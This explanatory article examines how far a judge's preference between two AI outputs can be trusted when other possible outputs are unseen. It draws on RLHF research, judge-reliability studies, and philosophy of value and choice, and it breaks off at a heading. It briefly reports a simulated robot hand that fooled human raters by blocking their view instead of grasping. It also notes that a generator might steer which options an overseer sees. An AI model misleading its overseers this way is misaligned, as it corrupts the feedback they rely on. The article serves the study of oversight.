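# Judging one AI output better than another when the full set of options is unknown

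## What does it mean to judge AI outputs without knowing all the options?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer one request in many different ways. To train such a model, or to decide which of its answers to use, people and other AI models have to judge which answers are better. The judge usually reads two outputs and picks the better one. The judge never gets a list of everything else the model could have written, because nobody has one. How far to trust the verdict therefore depends partly on the judge and partly on the missing outputs.

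Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system for a plan to shorten long waits at the outpatient clinics. She has to approve whatever the hospital does next, so she is the overseer, a judge who supervises an AI system. The system is the generator because it produces what she judges. It gives her two plans. Plan A opens the clinics on three evenings a week. Plan B sends patients text reminders and offers cancelled slots to people further down the waiting list. She prefers B because it costs less and she doubts she could staff the evenings. Nobody has shown her plan C, under which family doctors would get written advice from a specialist within two days, so many patients would never need an appointment.

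Someone comparing two AI outputs, A and B, might be right that B is better and still make a mistake by carrying it out. She might also reverse her verdict on A and B after seeing a third option, C, even though A and B haven't changed.

### Possible, generated and shown options

It matters which set of options C belongs to. The widest set holds every plan that could be produced, and it is too large for anyone to list. Language models build text from word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows 50,000<sup>500</sup> texts of 500 fragments, a number with 2,350 digits. Almost all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to read. If C belongs only to this widest set, nobody has written it or is hiding it. The overseer can reduce her ignorance by asking for more plans or ringing a colleague at another hospital, but neither she nor any other judge could eliminate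 it.

The generated options are the plans the system actually wrote. Suppose it wrote eight drafts, a filter passed on two of them, A and B, and C was one of the other six. All eight drafts are on record, so the overseer could learn about the missing six by reading them. How the filter works also matters. If it drew two drafts at random, she can infer something from A and B about what a typical draft looks like. If it kept the two that another model scored highest, then C is missing because that model scored it lower, perhaps wrongly. If the generator influenced the selection, A may have been included because it is weaker than B.

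A judge who is shown options A and B may still know little about what each would do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people rated a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between them and the object, and they could not tell this from a grasp. The paper also cites a study in which people checked AI-written summaries with no time limit and missed over half of the critical errors. Mistakes like these make the comparison of A with B unreliable whether or not C exists.

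### Scores and comparisons

A judge can give each output a pointwise score, rating it on its own, say from 1 to 10. She might give A a 6 and B a 7 without comparing them. In a pairwise comparison, she sees both and says which is better, or in some set-ups declares a tie. Many raters find this easier because they have no firm sense of how good a single option is in isolation. Some forms also ask how much better the winner is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training from preferences, describes an eight-step scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The scale runs from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers still reduced each rating to "A" or "B" before training on it.

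Scoring two answers separately and comparing them directly can produce quite different results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of cases when scoring them one at a time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties. So a judge's preference in a direct comparison is weak evidence that the answers differ in quality.

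Yet pointwise scores can hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct values, and about 60% of the 7,000 pairs tied. On the 3,662 tied pairs where the reference data favoured one answer, a direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and the pick was right in 78.5% of cases. Much of the contrast with Tripathi and colleagues' results is probably because they built their pairs to be equal, while most of Landesberg's pairs contained a better answer, but an overseer does not know in advance which sort of pair she has.

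Developers use these verdicts in training above all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the outline that Casper and colleagues give, has three steps:

1. People judge outputs from the generator, often in pairs.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from those judgements to give any output a numerical score. For pairs, a formula named the Bradley–Terry model usually supplies the link.
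3. They adjust the generator so that its outputs earn higher scores.

With an AI judge in the first step, this becomes training from AI feedback. According to Lambert, how much of each kind of feedback goes into the latest models is not public. In either case, the judge only compares pairs, but the generator is trained against a pointwise score that extends to outputs no judge has seen. Lambert also warns that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct in any wider sense, because it only had to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer shown was wrong.

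Best-of-n selection is simpler. The generator writes n outputs for one request, and a judge or reward model picks the one to keep. (The hospital's filter did nearly this, but kept two of eight.) In Landesberg's example, four candidates have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 candidate. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74, the average of the four. Developers can use best-of-n while a user waits for an answer or during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one such training procedure, rejection sampling, in which a reward model ranks many completions and the generator then trains on the top ones.

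Judges also rank whole AI models. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one or for a tie. Pointwise scoring is better suited to tasks where absolute quality matters, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where a judge marks one student's solution to a maths problem against a reference answer.

### Repeatable, accurate, stable

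A judge's verdict can be "reliable" in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. A verdict is repeatable if the judge gives it again when asked a second time, or when shown the two outputs in the opposite order. It is accurate if it matches a reference label, which is the verdict an experiment treats as correct. It is stable if it stays the same when the set of options changes, for example if B still beats A after C is added.

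Repeatability is the easiest to measure. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 pairs of answers to two older OpenAI models fifty times. His flip rate is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of trials)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few pairs were close to it. Around three in ten never flipped, and 28% had a flip rate above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of close quality and shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the average mixes chance with the effect of order and is best read as the result of a stress test.

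Accuracy depends on the label, and labels are often approximations themselves. In Landesberg's main experiment, the label was a score that came with the dataset. In a mathematics test it was objective correctness, and in some smaller trials it was another AI model's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns against treating human annotation as an absolute gold standard, based on a study in which different people judged the two orders of each pair. For the hospital, the label might be the majority view of a panel of experienced managers. It could also be waiting times a year later, but the hospital cannot run both A and B on the same patients in the same year.

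A judge can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a rule that always prefers the shorter plan gives the same verdict every time, whatever order the plans come in and whatever other options exist, but it would be a bad way to choose a plan for running a hospital.

Real judges show milder versions of this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. When Qwen was asked the same thing again, its agreement with itself was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But it preferred the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, so its verdicts were much less repeatable when the order was swapped. It was also not very accurate. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the labels was 0.289,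 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 on the same questions and had almost no position bias.

The reverse case is accuracy without repeatability. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had Google's small Gemma-3-4B model compare school texts for readability, with each pair shown in both orders. It chose the same text both times in only 22% of pairs. If a judge must name a winner and the correct answer is the same in both orders, every flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict. With 78% of pairs flipped, at least 39% of the verdicts were wrong, so Gemma was right at most 61% of the time. Even so, the overall ranking of texts computed from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ratings, about the same as for a judge that kept its verdict in 78% of pairs.

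This works because a pair whose verdict flips with the order counts as a tie once both orders go into the ranking, and the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders came disproportionately from pairs where the texts were far apart. A ranking of 200 texts can tolerate many ties. An overseer with one pair of plans has no other comparisons to average over, so a verdict that flips with the order is no use to her.

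Adding an option can also change a model's relative probabilities while barely affecting its accuracy. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into categories and gives each category a probability. They offered it the right category and its strongest wrong alternative, then added a third option. Depending on the third option, the typical shift would change odds of 2 to 1 between the original two to between 2.4 and 3.4 to 1, or move them as far the other way. The shifts were larger than the model's run-to-run noise, and they occurred even when the third option was a news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. Accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three.

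Rajput and colleagues then tried a separate yes-or-no question for each category. The scores became almost perfectly stable, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. These options were category labels rather than AI outputs, so the numbers may not carry over to plans like A and B. Tripathi and colleagues did test AI outputs. They showed Meta's Llama-3-70B three answers, then swapped the third for a different one. The order of the first two reversed in 7.1% of cases when the third answer was listed last and in 13.5% when it was listed first. They report no repeat run with the same three answers, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those reversals.

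Steady verdicts from an AI judge can also mislead, because they may just mean that the judge is not detecting much. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI judges' verdicts stay when only irrelevant features of an answer change, and separately how well the judges respond when the quality being tested changes. Among judges that did well on the first measure, the scores were 0.945 for consistency and 0.319 for responsiveness.

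In the hospital example, anyone can check whether the overseer's verdict is repeatable using only A and B, by asking her again next week with the plans in the other order. Checking its accuracy requires a trustworthy label for that pair, which may be hard to get but does not require C. Asking her again about A and B cannot show whether her verdict is stable, meaning that it would stay the same if C appeared, unless her method excludes other options by design, as scoring each plan separately is meant to do. Even a verdict with all three properties would not make B the best plan available, since C might be better than both. The question is which of these properties a judge's verdict can have when only A and B are in view.

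## What does a comparison of two outputs establish, and what does it leave open?

The hospital manager who prefers plan B to plan A has not said how good B is. In his blog post *Optimizing with comparisons*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, makes a case for asking judges only which option they prefer. He imagines training a system by having a person rate their approval of each action a with a number V(a) between 0 and 1. When he imagined doing the rating himself, it felt very hard, because the right number seemed to depend on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done.

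The manager would have the same trouble. If she thinks the system can only rearrange ideas she already knows, she might consider B a decent effort and give it 8 out of 10. If she then hears that the system has redesigned referrals for other hospitals, she might consider B a weak effort and lower her rating to 5. Her rating would change even though B had not, because the rating included a guess about plans she had never seen.

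She doesn't need that guess to compare B with A. Christiano writes the comparison as a function C(a, a′) that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the first option is better. He assumes that swapping the options only flips the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Real judges often break this rule, but a developer can impose it by asking in both orders and taking half the difference:

C\*(a, a′) = ½ [C(a, a′) − C(a′, a)]

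Say the manager scores B 0.6 above A when she reads B first, and A 0.2 above B when she reads A first. The formula gives B an advantage of ½(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2. Her preference reverses with the order, as we would expect from a judge who prefers B by 0.2 and adds 0.4 to whichever output she reads first.

Christiano sees another problem with ratings. If the system is to learn from small improvements, options that differ in any important way need noticeably different scores. The rater then has to be sensitive to slight differences and also consistent across thousands of separate judgements, and these demands conflict. GPT-5 fell short on sensitivity in Landesberg's experiment, where it tended to use about twenty values on a 100-point scale. Christiano thought comparisons would matter most in training from human feedback. He expected them to help most early on, when all the outputs are bad and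 their ratings would bunch at the bottom of the scale.

### What cancels in a comparison

Christiano has also argued that subtracting one rating from another can hide a small difference. Suppose someone wants to know whether a cup of coffee would be good for Alice. He could estimate how happy she will be in a year with and without it, then subtract. Each estimate depends on her job, her health and her family, and will probably be off by far more than the coffee's effect, so nearly all of the result is error. If he asks directly what difference the coffee makes, he can ignore whatever the two futures share.

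Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose B is truly better than A by 1 point, and each of the manager's ratings contains two errors. One comes from misreading that particular plan and has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 1. The other comes from her standard, which is stricter on some days than on others, and has a standard deviation of 3.

If she rates A on Monday and B on Thursday, the difference between the two ratings includes all four errors. If the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up to 1² + 3² + 1² + 3² = 20, so the difference has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, around a true value of 1. If the errors also follow a bell curve, B gets the higher rating only about 59% of the time.

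If she reads the plans side by side, she is equally strict with both, so her strictness doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining variance is 1² + 1² = 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 and a correct verdict about 76% of the time. To be as accurate with separate ratings, she would have to rate each plan on ten different days and average the results.

| True gap between the plans | Correct order from two separate ratings | Correct order side by side |
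|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 64% |
| 1 | 59% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 98% |

The gain comes from judging both plans in one sitting. The manager would get most of it if she scored each plan then, using the same standard for both.

Errors that affect only one of the plans don't cancel. Suppose she overrates any plan with a detailed budget, A has one and B doesn't, and this is worth 1.5 points to A. Side by side, A looks better by half a point on average, and she picks the right plan only about 36% of the time. Repeating the comparison and averaging the results would make her more certain of the wrong answer. So the case for comparing depends on which kind of error dominates. Christiano hopes that the error in a comparison depends on the size of the difference between the two actions and not on how good each one is. He expects human judges to be right in sufficiently obvious cases and a noisy guide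 in complicated ones.

The cancellation also removes information about how good the plans are overall. If the manager had a score V for every plan, her comparison would be C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′). Adding 3 points to every plan's score, or subtracting 30, would leave every comparison unchanged. So even a complete and error-free set of comparisons among a thousand plans is equally consistent with all of them being excellent and with all of them harming patients. Her shifting standard and the overall level of the plans each add the same number to both scores, so the subtraction removes them together.

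### All the considerations, or all the options

People often say that a verdict like the manager's is "only relative" and so can't be a judgement of what is better all things considered. This mixes up two distinctions. A judgement can rest on one consideration or on all of them, and it can cover two options or every option. Any combination is possible:

| | Two options | Every option |
|---|---|---|
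| **One consideration** | B costs less than A. | B is the cheapest plan available. |
| **All considerations** | B is better than A, all things considered. | B is the best plan available. |

The manager can work through the left-hand column by thinking harder about A and B. She can ask whether patients who work during the day could use B's cancelled slots, whether the nurses would accept evening shifts, and what happens to people who don't read text messages. But she would need to know about the other plans to move from the left-hand column to the right, even for something as simple as cost.

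The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard account of all-things-considered judgement in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", a 1970 essay on how someone can judge one act to be better and still do another. In his view, a comparison based on one reason holds only relative to that reason. B is better than A in so far as it is cheaper, and A is better than B in so far as it reaches people with daytime jobs. Both statements can be true, just as two pieces of evidence can support opposite conclusions. An all-things-considered judgement has the same form, but it is relative to everything relevant that the person knows, believes or values.

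The "things" in Davidson's phrase "all things considered" are the considerations a person holds, so she can reach an all-things-considered judgement without being omniscient or having a list of options. Davidson defines a weak-willed act using two options: a person does one thing while believing that another is open to him and would be better, all things considered. Davidson thinks this person breaks the principle that we should perform the act we judge *best* on all the available reasons. Following that principle takes more knowledge than noticing that one has broken it, because anyone who knows of one better act he could have done knows that he did not do the best one.

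New information can therefore upset the manager's choice in two ways. She might learn that the text-message system doesn't work with the hospital's booking software. This is a new consideration about B, and it could reverse her verdict on A and B. Or she might learn of plan C, which normally leaves that verdict alone and only makes it a poor reason for carrying out B. (If C did reverse the verdict, the verdict would be menu-dependent, which is a different problem.)

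A judge also has to know what the comparison is about. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, and she calls the respect that governs a comparison its covering value. A judge could compare A and B as ways to shorten waits this winter, as uses of next year's budget, or as plans that the staff would tolerate. A covering value can have many parts, and an all-things-considered comparison needs a broad one, such as "what is best for the hospital and its patients." If the only question on a form is "Which is better?", each judge has to choose the covering value, so two judges who disagree about A and B may be answering different questions.

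### When neither output is better

Sometimes the manager will think hard about A and B and be unable to put either first. Calling this a tie is a strong claim, because if A and B were exactly equal, any improvement to A, however small, would make it better than B. If the hospital finds a way to run A for £1,000 less, and the manager agrees that the cheaper version beats the old A but still can't rank it above B, then A and B were not equal.

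Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Chang builds on it in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002). She thinks that A and B can still be compared, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to rank for creativity, but Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a bad painter she made up. She then imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

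The weak point is the premise about tiny steps. It resembles the premise that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, which, applied repeatedly, implies that a single grain is a heap. Chang argues that the two cases differ. John Broome, another philosopher of value, thinks "better than" is vague in such cases, so no fourth relation is needed.

An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but she should know that a form accepting only "A" or "B" records real ties, cases of parity and plain ignorance as wins for one of the outputs. Adding a box for ties helps with real ties but may mislabel the other two cases. A quick check is to improve one option slightly and ask again. If the judge immediately prefers the improved option, the two were about equal. If the judge is still undecided, there was some other reason for the indecision.

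In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other option, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal when some pairs are unranked. If x and y are both better than z, and neither x nor y is at least as good as the other, then x and y are both maximal and nothing is optimal. If x and y were equally good, both would be optimal.

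In Sen's example, a man named Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen says that Ashraf may reason as far as reason can take him and still be unable to rank the two outcomes. This gap in his ranking would be a result of his reasoning, not of laziness or confusion. He can still rank many other pairs, and can judge that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. The lack of a common unit for lives and monuments does not explain the gap, because people can rank things without one. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose the banana without measuring both in the same unit.

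Sen calls a gap like Ashraf's assertive, because more thought or information would not close it. A gap is tentative if the chooser could close it with more time or facts but has to act now. Sen counts as tentative the case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which was better. He says one stack was probably bigger, but since the donkey couldn't tell which, it should have eaten either. It died because it insisted on the optimal option when a maximal one would have been enough.

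This is good advice for a manager who can't choose between A and B, but it doesn't help her with C, a plan she hasn't been shown. Whether an option is optimal or maximal depends on the set it belongs to. If she has correctly judged B better than A, B is optimal among the plans she was shown. But if C is better than B, B is not even maximal among the possible plans. The donkey had a different problem, because it could see both haystacks and didn't know how to rank them.

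Sen sometimes states the standard more loosely, as choosing an option to which there is no *identifiably* better alternative. B meets that standard when the manager has seen only A and B, but a generator could make almost any plan meet it by showing the plan next to a worse one.

### Comparing without knowing the best

Sen's work on justice contains a well-known argument that the manager can trust a comparison even if she can't know the best plan. John Rawls's theory of justice begins with the principles of a fully just society, but Sen argues against him that we can judge one society more just than another without first describing a fully just one. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports Sen's analogy with art: we don't need to know what the perfect picture would be to tell whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh. *Reason and Justice* gives the political example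 of Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft, who both wanted to abolish slavery. They could agree that a society without slavery was more just even though they had different ideals, since Smith would probably have left more to markets after abolition.

Sen adds that knowing the best option wouldn't be enough either, because we would still need a way to measure how far each alternative is from it (Valentini, *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*). That distance is hard to measure. Suppose the best possible plan for the hospital is to open the clinics on three evenings a week and hire twenty nurses to staff them. Plan A has the evenings but no new nurses. It has more in common with the ideal than B does, but if there is nobody to run the clinics, it may be the worst plan of the three. To see this, the manager has to think about what the plans would do for patients, and she can then compare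 A with B directly.

Critics of Sen reply that his examples are too easy. *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accepts that we can recognize blatant injustices without a theory of the ideal, but denies that this is true of complex cases, such as a choice between two types of welfare state. Valentini grants that we know without any theory that a society with arbitrary arrests is worse than one that is otherwise the same without them. But people's intuitions are shaky or divided about whether the society with arbitrary arrests is worse than one where part of the population is destitute, or whether a country with the death penalty is less just than one that has abolished it but has far more serious crime. In her view, these are the cases where we need a general account of what justice requires.

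A similar objection appears in La Vie des idées, a French journal of ideas. It responds to Sen's example that we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest of all. The objection is that everybody agrees on how to measure a mountain, while disputes about justice are partly about which measure to use, such as liberty or collective happiness.

Both objections seem right to test Sen's examples against harder ones, but they show that a standard of comparison is missing. Chang's account of covering values also requires one. The manager can't compare a cheap plan with a fast one until she knows roughly how much money it is worth to shorten the wait by a week, and she can work that out without knowing what other plans exist. Valentini's defence of Rawls even supplies an example of such a standard. Rawls ranks basic liberties above fair equality of opportunity,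 and fair equality of opportunity above the distribution of wealth. Someone who accepts this order can use it to compare many pairs of unjust societies. A hospital could likewise tell its judges to put patient safety first, waiting times second and cost third, and they could apply the rule to A and B without knowing about any other plan. The rule would still leave some comparisons unsettled, as Rawls's does when two basic liberties conflict.

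Another of Valentini's replies is a stronger objection to the view that comparisons are all we need. If there is a point at which a society is fully just, its citizens have an interest in knowing where that point is, so that they can decide whether to keep changing things or leave them alone. The manager similarly has to decide whether to approve B now or ask the system for more plans. Knowing that B is better than A gives her almost no help with that decision.

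### Improvements that lead away from the best

Suppose the manager accepts all this and decides to keep improving on whatever she has. The philosopher John Simmons objected to this strategy in 2010 by comparing justice to height in a mountain range. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak and have to come down to reach the highest one.

The late Gerald Gaus turned the picture into a model. In the version that Gaus (2018) sets out, a society has four areas of decision: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each of them to the market, to a bureaucracy or to a democratic vote, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible societies. (With ten areas there would be 59,049.) Today a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market handles everything else, and one particular observer scores this society at 50 for justice. Her ideal scores 100. It keeps the market for private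 goods and puts the other three areas to a vote. She now considers two reforms:

- **A vote on public goods.** The society becomes more like the ideal, but with incomes still left to the market the rich may dominate the vote. Justice falls to 40.
- **A bureaucracy for incomes.** The society becomes less like the ideal, since the ideal decides incomes by vote. Incomes become fairer all the same, and justice rises to 60.

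Someone who must choose between more justice now and a society closer to her ideal faces what Gaus calls "The Choice". He traces it to the way institutions affect one another, using a model from evolutionary biology with N features, each of which interacts with K others. When K is zero, each feature adds its own amount to the total, so improving them one at a time leads to the highest total. When every feature interacts with every other, changing one can raise or lower the total unpredictably. Many combinations are then local peaks, which no single change can improve even though a much better combination exists.

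Gaus considers Sen more right than wrong, despite this apparent argument for aiming at the ideal, according to *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, an article from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Going downhill makes some people's lives worse now in the hope of a gain that may never come. The observer who can't say how her society would work two reforms from now also has little reason to trust the score of 100 she gave to an even more distant one. Gaus expects her to revise that score drastically as she gets closer.

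The verdict on a pair can still be correct, as it is in the example, where 60 is more than 50. But a series of correct verdicts may not lead to the best option. The manager could choose B, ask for five variations on it, choose the best of them, and repeat until she has a superb system of text reminders. She might be right at every step and never come across C, which has nothing to do with reminders.

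Gaus's model shows a limit to the claim that an all-things-considered comparison of two options needs no list of the others. Suppose that B ties the hospital to a five-year contract and uses up the money that C would need. This counts against B in a comparison with A, but the manager can't weigh it properly unless she knows something about C. The problem hardly arises for outputs that don't rule out other options, such as two drafts of a letter, but a judge comparing plans that commit money or people for years needs at least a rough idea of what else she might want to do with those resources.

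### Is the winner good enough?

Plan B can be better than plan A even if both are unacceptable. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, notes that if we only want to choose among available societies, a theory that orders them from less to more just is enough, and it needn't give any meaning to the line between just and unjust. An ordering therefore doesn't by itself establish whether any of the options is acceptable. If the hospital must see every patient within eighteen weeks, and A would cut the wait to thirty weeks and B to twenty-five, B is better but still doesn't meet the requirement.

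The manager can get some of the information she lacks by comparing B with leaving the clinics as they are. If B loses that comparison, she shouldn't carry it out, however clearly it beat A. If B wins, she knows it is better than doing nothing, but it may still fall short of what the hospital owes its patients. To find that out, she has to judge B on its own against the eighteen-week rule. This is easier than rating B out of ten, because the rule sets the threshold and she only has to decide whether B meets it.

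### How far is the winner from the best?

Here a little probability helps. Suppose that the system writes k drafts independently of one another, and that a perfect judge picks the best of them. Rank everything the system might write in answer to this request, each draft counted by how likely the system is to write it, and call the best fraction p the top group. A single draft misses the top group with probability 1 − p. All k drafts miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If even one of them lands in the group, the perfect judge will pick a draft from the group. So

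chance that the winner is in the top fraction p = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With two drafts, the chance that at least one is in the top tenth is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. So even with a flawless judge, the manager's winning plan will fall outside the best tenth of what the system could have given her about four times out of five.

| Top group | Chance with 2 drafts | Chance with 8 drafts | Drafts needed for a 95% chance |
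|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 75% | 99.6% | 5 |
| Best tenth | 19% | 57% | 29 |
| Best 1% | 2% | 8% | 299 |
| Best 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2,995 |

She does learn something about B from the comparison. On average, a single random draft falls at the midpoint of the ranking, and the better of two random drafts falls two-thirds of the way up. But the better of two is still in the bottom half one time in four.

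The same formula applies to acceptability. If 30% of the system's drafts would meet the hospital's standard, a perfect judge with two drafts ends up with an acceptable plan 51% of the time. In the other 49%, she correctly picks the better draft, but it still doesn't meet the standard. Lambert warns that the chosen answer in training data is often wrong in any wider sense, and this is one way that can happen without anyone making a mistake.

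An imperfect judge lowers these figures. Suppose the judge picks the better of two drafts 76% of the time, as in the side-by-side example, regardless of the gap between them. The winner is in the top tenth if both drafts are (0.1² = 1%), or if exactly one is (18%) and the judge picks it. The total chance is 1% + 0.76 × 18%, or about 15%. It falls to about 12% with the 59% accuracy of separate ratings, and to 10% with a coin toss. Replacing the coin toss with a perfect judge therefore adds nine percentage points, while going from two drafts to eight with a perfect judge adds another 38. For a manager who wants something near the top of the system's range, the number of drafts can matter more than the quality of the judging, if her judge can handle eight.

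She also has to know how the system produced the drafts, because the formula assumes they are independent. If she asks for "two different plans" in a single request, the system writes the second with the first as part of its input, and the formula no longer applies as it stands. It also matters how the filter cut the system's eight drafts to two, which she can't tell from the two she sees. If the filter reliably kept the best two, B is the best of eight, and its chance of being in the top tenth is 57%. If the filter drew two at random, the chance is 19%.

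A draft's rank doesn't measure its quality, either. If the system's drafts are all much alike, the best 1% may be barely better than the average, and producing 299 drafts would be a waste of time. If a few are brilliant and the rest are poor, the manager loses a lot by stopping at two. She can't tell which is the case from comparing A and B, though reading another ten drafts would give her some idea.

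The ranking also includes only plans this system might write in response to this request. Suppose it proposes written advice from specialists once in 10,000 drafts. The 299 drafts that almost guarantee a plan from its best 1% would include that proposal about 3% of the time. If the system never proposes the idea, because nothing in its training or the manager's request leads to it, more drafts won't help. Even if she judged every draft perfectly, she would still be choosing between evening clinics and text messages.

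## Can the verdict on two outputs depend on options that are not in view?

If nobody shows the hospital manager plan C, she may end up with a worse plan than she could have had. It is less obvious that C could make her wrong about A and B, because whether B is better than A doesn't seem to depend on what else the system might have written.

Theories of rational choice include a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding or removing a third option should not change how the first two compare. A verdict that violates this condition is called menu-dependent, since economists call a set of options a menu. But people use the name IIA for at least three conditions, and a judge can meet one while violating another.

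### One name, three conditions

For a single chooser, the usual version is the contraction condition, which Sen calls property α. If someone would choose x from a set of options, she should still be willing to choose x after some of the other options are removed. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who breaks this condition by choosing apple pie over brownies, but choosing brownies when he hears that there is also crème caramel. The manager would break it by choosing B from A and B, but A from A, B and C. Choosing C from all three would not break it, since she would just like C better.

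The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a version for choosers who don't always choose the same way. It concerns the ratio of two probabilities:

P(A from S) ÷ P(B from S) = P(A from {A, B}) ÷ P(B from {A, B})

If the manager picks B twice as often as A when those are the only plans, she must still pick B twice as often as A when C is available, even if she usually picks C. The decision model that Rajput and colleagues tested violated this version when a third category shifted the odds between the first two. Sensible choosers can violate it too. Suppose she picks A and B equally often, and the system then adds a copy of B under another title. She would probably keep picking A half the time and split the other half evenly between the two copies. The odds of A against the original B would rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although her opinion of the plans hasn't changed.

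The economist Kenneth Arrow used the name for the condition that a group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how its members rank A and B. Suppose five doctors each give 2 points to their favourite plan, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three of them rank the plans B, A, C and the other two rank them A, C, B. Plan A gets 7 points and B gets 6. Then the two doctors who prefer A decide that C is the worst plan and change their ranking to A, B, C. A still has 7 points, but B now has 8 and wins, even though the plans are the same and no doctor has changed their mind about A and B.

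### Why a comparison looks safe

In *Rethinking the Good*, the philosopher Temkin (2014) describes a natural way of thinking about value called the Internal Aspects View, on which how good an outcome is depends only on what that outcome is like. In principle, we could then give each outcome a score V by looking at it alone, and A would be better than B exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). A third option C can't affect this comparison because its score isn't part of the condition. Temkin points out that the view therefore implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

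The argument doesn't require anyone to know the scores. A judge may be unsure of V(A), and V(A) may not even have a precise value, but learning about C still wouldn't change what A is like. The argument works well when a judge compares two translations for accuracy, because a third translation can't make either of them more or less accurate.

But the argument assumes that the judge can find everything relevant to an option's value in the option itself, which is false for many of the plans a hospital manager has to compare.

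### What else the money could buy

Suppose the hospital has £500,000 to spend. Plan A would cost all of it and do patients 10 points' worth of good. Plan B would do 7 points' worth and cost £200,000, leaving £300,000 for something else.

If that £300,000 buys new waiting-room software worth 2 points, A is better, by 10 points to 9. If it buys the specialist advice in plan C, and this adds 4 points to B's score, B is better, by 11 points to 10. A is better when its extra 3 points exceed the value of whatever the saved money would buy. This value is the opportunity cost of A's higher price, and it comes from an option outside the pair.

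The manager can get this wrong without her answers showing it. People in experiments often overlook opportunity costs, and if she does too, she may choose A every time, whichever option she sees first. She could still choose A after seeing C, if she thinks of C only as a rival to A and B and not as a use for the money.

But usually only some of the possible options matter. Suppose nobody at the hospital would ever think of specialist advice, and the £300,000 would go on the software. Then A leads to the better result, even though B and C together would be better still. Ethicists have long disagreed about cases like this. Actualists judge a choice by what the person would in fact do next, and possibilists by what she could do next. An actualist manager only needs to predict how the hospital would spend the money.

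She can also use a going rate, which replaces a long list of options with one number. If £100,000 usually buys the hospital 0.8 points of benefit, £300,000 buys about 2.4, which is less than 3, so she should choose A. Somebody still has to know enough about the hospital's other options to estimate the rate, and it works badly when the money would go on a single large purchase.

One option can also change how much good another does. If the hospital also adopts written advice from specialists, fewer patients will need appointments, so filling cancelled slots may do less good. So even if C costs nothing, the manager may need to know whether the hospital is about to adopt it before she can say how good B is.

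### Regret about missing options

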